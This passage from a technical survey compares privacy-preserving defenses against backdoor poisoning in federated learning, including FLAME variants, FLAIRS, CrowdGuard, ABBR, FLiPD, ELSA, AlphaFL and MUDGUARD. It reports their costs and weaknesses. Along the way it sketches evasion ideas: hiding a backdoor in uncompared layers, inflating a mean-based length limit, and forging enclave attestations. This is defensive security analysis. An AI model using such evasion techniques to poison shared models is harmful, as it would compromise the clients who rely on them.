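The FLGUARD abstract mentions inference attacks by a "malicious aggregator", but as Li and colleagues point out, the private version protects clients only if the two servers follow the protocol and do not collude. A cheating server could in principle tamper with its shares of the accept-or-reject labels so that only one client's update enters the average, and the new global model would then expose that update.

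In his 2025 bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience*, Yordanov rebuilt FLAME to withstand such cheating. He used the SPDZ2k protocol, which pairs every hidden value x with a hidden check value αx, where neither server knows the key α. A server that alters its share of x would also have to alter the check value to match, with about a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of guessing correctly. The protocol detects cheating even if only one of the two servers is honest, but it does not protect against collusion between them.

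Yordanov also built a "leaky" variant, which shows the servers the length of each update and the cosine distance between each pair so that they can do the clustering and find the median in the open. He ran both variants on a single laptop with a simulated network:

| Clients | Parameters | Private variant | Its cosine step alone | Leaky variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 6.4 s | 1.5 s | 6.0 s |
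| 30 | 100,000 | 24.3 s | 14.8 s | 23.4 s |
| 50 | 100,000 | 55.0 s | 41.1 s | 53.1 s |
| 10 | 300,000 | 19.4 s | 5.0 s | 18.5 s |

With 50 clients, the servers exchanged 8.3 gigabytes, 8.0 of them in the cosine step. The laptop could not complete the larger runs with 300,000 parameters. At the same rate, the cosine step alone would take about 18 minutes for 50 CIFAR-10 models, somewhat longer than all of private FLAME took on its two servers. The actual time would be even longer, because Yordanov's times include generating the noise but not preparing the multiplication triples.

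He concludes that the leaky variant is not worth its loss of privacy. It saves less than two seconds out of 55, because the servers still must compute the cosine distances on hidden data before revealing them. A server can use the lengths and distances to work out the inner product of any two updates, which shows which clients have similar data and which stand out. If the server also colludes with a client, it knows that client's update in full and can measure all the others against it.

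Yordanov measured speed and did not repeat the backdoor tests. He also replaced FLAME's Gaussian noise with sums of twelve bounded random integers, and notes that FLAME's theorem would need further analysis to cover the new noise. To speed up the comparisons, he suggests comparing only a sample of the pairs of updates or only some layers of the model. Both ideas would need new attack tests, since an attacker who knows which layers the servers compare could put the backdoor in the others.

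## Trusted hardware and simpler checks as ways to cut cost and trust

A single round of private FLAME can take hours, and clients must trust two servers to follow the protocol and never collude. Trusted hardware addresses both problems by letting one server run the filter on unencrypted updates inside an area of a chip that the server's operator cannot read.

### Filtering inside a protected chip

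A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor, and the program running inside it is an enclave. The processor works on unencrypted data in its own caches and registers, but encrypts the data with a key specific to the enclave before storing it in outside memory, where even the operating system can read only the encrypted form. Commercial versions include Intel's SGX, AMD's SEV and ARM's TrustZone.

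Before sending its update, a client uses remote attestation to check that the enclave is real and runs the expected program. A trusted component of the chip computes a hash of the loaded program and signs the hash. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expects. If both are correct, the client and the enclave agree on a key for encrypting the update. Attestation doesn't prove that the program is harmless, so someone still has to inspect the code.

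Earlier researchers had run Krum in enclaves on ordinary processors, but Li and colleagues considered this too slow for comparing long updates. Their system, FLAIRS, uses a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture to do many calculations at once. A round has seven steps:

1. The server sets up a TEE on an FPGA in the cloud.
2. The clients attest the TEE, including the circuits loaded onto the FPGA, and agree on keys with it.
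3. Each client encrypts its model with its own key.
4. The clients send the encrypted models to the server.
5. The server stores them in memory.
6. The TEE and the FPGA run FLAME's filtering, clipping and noising.
7. The server returns the new global model to all clients.

FLAIRS computes the cosine distances in a chain of stages. With four clients, the first stage keeps update 1 and compares it with updates 2, 3 and 4 as they pass through. The second stage keeps update 2 and compares it with 3 and 4, and the third compares 3 with 4. All six comparisons take one pass, so the time should grow in proportion to the number of clients, not its square. But this works only if the FPGA has room for enough stages. On the device-traffic data, going from 50 to 100 clients made this step 4.6 times slower.

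The advertised speed-ups are about 300 times on device traffic and more than 506 times on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues measured them against FLAME under two-party computation:

| Data | Clients | FLAME under two-party computation | FLAIRS | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device traffic | 10 | 108.16 s | 0.08 s | 1,340 |
| Device traffic | 50 | 269.35 s | 0.71 s | 382 |
| Device traffic | 100 | 876.96 s | 3.04 s | 289 |
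| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 134.93 s | 0.26 s | 513 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 766.12 s | 1.51 s | 507 |

Nearly all of the speed-up comes from dropping two-party computation, which Li and colleagues call impractical for such defenses. The FPGA is only 1.7 times faster than plain FLAME on the 50 CIFAR-10 models. The FLAIRS times also exclude attestation and decrypting incoming models. Li and colleagues report no new backdoor tests.

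FLAIRS also requires less trust in the server. It is designed to be secure even if the operator controls all the server's software and departs from the protocol in any way, and there is no second server to collude with. But clients must trust the chip's manufacturer and the isolation the chip provides. If the FPGA is in a cloud data center, setting up the TEE also requires the vendor or a trusted third party.

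### Letting clients test one another's models

FLAIRS makes FLAME faster but keeps its filter, which can mistake honest clients with unusual data for attackers. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) uses enclaves to run a different test that requires real data. Sadeghi co-authored the work, which was presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024.

In CrowdGuard, each client tests every local model on its own data, because the server has no suitable data. The server's enclave sends the models to the clients. A malicious client could otherwise mine them for information about other clients, so the tests run in enclaves on the clients' machines. The server attests these enclaves before sending any models, and the clients attest the server's enclave in turn.

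Honest clients rarely have examples of the trigger, so checking a model's answers is not enough. CrowdGuard therefore examines the outputs of every layer, including the hidden layers between input and answer. Rieger and colleagues argue that an attacker can't install a backdoor without changing how some neurons in these hidden layers behave, even on ordinary inputs.

For each test input and layer, the enclave measures the cosine and Euclidean distances between a local model's output and the global model's. It divides each distance by the same distance for the testing client's own model, subtracts 1 and squares the result, keeping its original sign. Squaring widens the gap between small and large deviations. For example, if the client's own model has a distance of 0.20, another honest model with a distance of 0.22 gets a ratio of 1.1 and a score of 0.01. A poisoned model with a distance of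 0.40 gets a ratio of 2 and a score of 1.

The enclave averages the scores for each class of input. It then reduces each model's scores to one number with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the models differ most. If most models are benign, the median value should come from a benign model. Statistical tests check whether the values above and below the median are spread the same way. If not, the enclave sorts the models into two clusters, discards the smaller one and tests again. Repeating these steps helps when different attackers plant different backdoors.

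Each client then votes on which models are clean. Attestation ensures that the client runs the right test, but a malicious client can still feed it false data. Under a simple majority vote, if 49 of 100 clients were malicious and voted for a poisoned model, one honest client's mistake would produce a tie. So the server instead sorts the clients' complete lists of votes into two clusters, drops the smaller cluster, and adopts the most common list in the larger one.

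In the standard test, nine of 20 clients were malicious and the clients had very different CIFAR-10 images. CrowdGuard correctly identified every poisoned and every honest model. It reduced backdoor accuracy from 80% to 0% and left main-task accuracy at 62%. Krum failed to remove the backdoor, while taking the median of each parameter removed it but reduced main-task accuracy to 10%. CrowdGuard's detection was also perfect with 49 malicious clients out of 100, and with attackers who trained their models to evade it. It failed only in the first round of training from a random starting model, when it accepted every client's model, but the backdoor did not take hold.

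Perfect scores in so many settings are impressive, but they come from two small image datasets and from attacks that the defense's designers adapted. Rieger and colleagues say that FLAME's filter fails when clients' data differ, but their comparison with six earlier defenses does not include FLAME.

Testing 20 models took a client 29.5 seconds in an SGX enclave and 18.1 seconds on the same processor without one. If an enclave slowed plain FLAME by the same factor, 50 CIFAR-10 models would take about four seconds, so the FPGA may account for little of FLAIRS's advantage. Communication is a bigger burden for CrowdGuard than the enclave slowdown. The server sends out about 400 models per round with 20 clients and about 10,000 with 100. That is feasible for a few hospitals but not for a large population of phones, whose manufacturers also restrict access to their TEEs. Rieger and colleagues suggest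 letting only some clients do the testing, but most of those clients might then be malicious.

### What enclaves leak

Sadeghi helped demonstrate a weakness of these designs in *Software Grand Exposure* (Brasser, Müller and colleagues, 2017), which describes an attack on SGX through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. An attacker's program shares the cache with the enclave, so it can measure which of its own entries the enclave has displaced and infer which memory addresses the enclave used. If those addresses depend on a secret, they reveal something about it. Brasser and colleagues found that no defense known at the time eliminated the attack.

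How much the cache reveals depends on the calculation. Averaging two updates uses the same addresses in the same order whatever the numbers are, so it leaks little. Clustering is riskier because its steps depend on the distances, and a leak could show which clients the filter rejected. Careful programming can remove such patterns. Rieger and colleagues cite the 2017 attack but exclude attacks on the TEE itself, pointing to later countermeasures. One is Dr. SGX, a 2019 system Sadeghi co-authored, which randomizes where an enclave's data is stored.

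Li and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware, which has become harder to defend. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses an inexpensive device placed between the processor and its memory to recover attestation keys from Intel servers. Anyone with such a key can forge an attestation for an enclave that does not exist, and clients would then encrypt their updates for the attacker. Intel and AMD responded that their products' protections do not cover physical attacks.

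For FLAIRS, this means that clients must trust the data center's staff as well as the chip. CrowdGuard is more exposed because it puts an enclave on every client's machine, including the attackers' own. An attacker who breaks into one of them can read every other client's model. (Intel, which makes SGX, helped fund both projects.)

### Cheaper comparisons on hidden updates

Cryptographic designs avoid these hardware risks, and several newer ones cost much less than private FLAME. Each gives something up.

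ABBR, a 2025 framework by Zhang and colleagues at Nankai University and elsewhere, avoids most of private FLAME's multiplications by shortening each update before the servers compare them. Each number in the shortened update is the sum of some randomly chosen parameters minus the sum of all the others, which each server can compute from its own shares. For 32 clients, this reduces an update from about 11 million numbers to 2,332 while approximately preserving the distances between updates.

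One round of private FLAME with these clients took 14,840 seconds, while ABBR's version took 133 seconds. Zhang and colleagues report almost the same resistance to attacks. However, the servers must choose the random combinations after the updates arrive, because an attacker who knew them in advance could design a change that cancels out in the shortened update. ABBR still assumes two honest-but-curious servers that do not collude. It is also much slower than trusted hardware. ABBR took 151 seconds to process 64 models about the size of the CIFAR-10 model, whereas FLAIRS processed 50 in 1.5 seconds.

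Another option is to reveal the distances between updates. In *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020), one of two servers learns these distances and runs an ordinary filter such as Krum on them, while the other learns the resulting average. Neither server sees an individual update, and the result is the same as running the filter on visible updates. The paper reports low overhead, but it tested only five clients, which gives ten pairs to compare. As in Yordanov's leaky version of FLAME, the servers must still compute the distances on hidden data, so revealing them saves little time.

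FLiPD, which Schneider co-authored, replaces the cosine distance with the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two bit strings differ. The Hamming distance takes less work to compute on shares. Chandran and colleagues add up each update's distances to all the others and reject any update whose total is more than two standard deviations from the mean. A client uploads 0.4 megabytes for a model with 100,000 parameters, about as much as without protection. The work between the servers still grows with the square of the number of clients.

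The filter is weaker than FLAME's. Hamming distance is a poor measure of how far apart ordinary numbers are. In four-bit binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so they differ in every position, while 0 and 8 differ in only one. The cutoff can also let a large group of attackers through. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and each has a scaled total of 1, while the honest clients have 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the attackers are exactly two standard deviations from the mean and the filter accepts them all. A larger group would be even closer to the mean.

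Chandran and colleagues tested FLiPD with 20% of clients malicious. When these clients swapped the labels in their handwritten-digit data, FLiPD's accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 83.6% for FLAME and 77.2% for plain averaging. Against scaled updates, FLiPD did slightly better than FLAME, with 89.6% accuracy compared with 88.1%. These figures measure accuracy on ordinary inputs, so they do not show how well FLiPD stops backdoors.

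### Checking only the size of an update

The servers can avoid pairwise comparisons by checking each update's length, √(x₁² + … + xₚ²), against a limit, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of clients. *ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) includes such a check for two servers. It also limits each number in the update, because arithmetic on shares wraps around. Modulo 100, for example, the update (10, 0) would have a squared length of 100, which wraps around to 0 and passes any length check.

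ELSA protects clients' privacy even if one server is malicious and colludes with malicious clients. Each client supplies the random numbers the servers use to process its update, so it can predict the messages they should exchange. The client sends the servers a short digest of these messages, which lets the honest server detect cheating. This protection adds 7 to 25% to the runtime. But a malicious server can still make the average wrong or undermine the length check.

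Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, in *AlphaFL* (2025), protect the result as well, using the kind of hidden check values that Yordanov used for FLAME. They report 25 to 79% more runtime than ELSA, but only if the malicious server does not collude with clients. In this version, every client learns the key behind the check values, and a client who passed it to a server would enable that server to forge them. A second version keeps the key from clients and takes 19 to 28 times as long as ELSA:

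| Clients | Parameters | ELSA | AlphaFL without collusion | AlphaFL with collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 1.42 s | 1.90 s | 28.67 s |
| 40 | 100,000 | 3.99 s | 7.15 s | 111.11 s |
| 10 | 300,000 | 4.45 s | 5.58 s | 84.84 s |
| 40 | 300,000 | 12.23 s | 21.39 s | 338.21 s |

AlphaFL also hides the length limit and which updates passed. It sets the limit to the mean length, whereas FLAME uses the median. This choice is questionable because an attacker could sacrifice one very large update to raise the limit and let another large one through. For example, with lengths of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 400, the median is 1.1 but the mean is about 81. AlphaFL's limit on individual numbers restricts this attack.

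A length check cannot detect a backdoor in an update of normal size. In the earlier four-client example, the suspicious update (−1,−1) has a length of 1.4, while the others, (2,1), (1,2) and (2,2), have lengths between 2.2 and 2.8. Any upper limit that accepts those three also accepts the suspicious one, even though it points the opposite way. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such checks miss backdoors triggered by rare inputs, and these backdoors can persist for many rounds. Honest clients have few examples of these inputs, so their training does little to correct the model's answers. An attacker can also preserve the backdoor by periodically weakening its updates. Rathee and colleagues reply that length checks stop many sophisticated attacks under realistic conditions and that no known defense stops them all.

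SAFELearning, from Zhang and colleagues at Stevens, has a similar weakness because it assumes that attackers are a small minority and must scale up their updates to succeed. It shows the server only the leading digits of each random subgroup's sum, which is enough to spot an unusually large total. Clients do not know who is in which subgroup, so attackers cannot spread themselves evenly across subgroups. The system's advantage is that it needs only one server, though that server must be honest-but-curious.

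### Separate models for separate groups

All these defenses need most clients to be honest, or at least most of those in a given round. *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) drops this requirement by giving up the single global model. The servers cluster the hidden updates by similarity, average each cluster separately and send each client only its own cluster's model, so they never have to decide which cluster is malicious. Even if 60 of 100 clients are attackers, their updates don't harm the other 40 as long as the clustering separates the two groups.

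Wang and colleagues report that attacks succeeded at most about 5% of the time and that accuracy was on average within about 0.8% of its level without attacks. With the optimized protocol, a round on CIFAR-10 took 48 seconds and 5.9 gigabytes of communication, compared with 24 seconds and 0.8 gigabytes for unprotected training. MUDGUARD needs at least three servers and tolerates malicious ones as long as they make up fewer than half.

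If a clustering mistake puts an honest client in a cluster of attackers, the attackers can subtract their own updates from the cluster's total and recover that client's update. MUDGUARD adds noise to the averages to prevent this. An honest client with unusual data may also end up in a small cluster and receive a model trained on almost only its own data, which defeats the purpose of federated learning.
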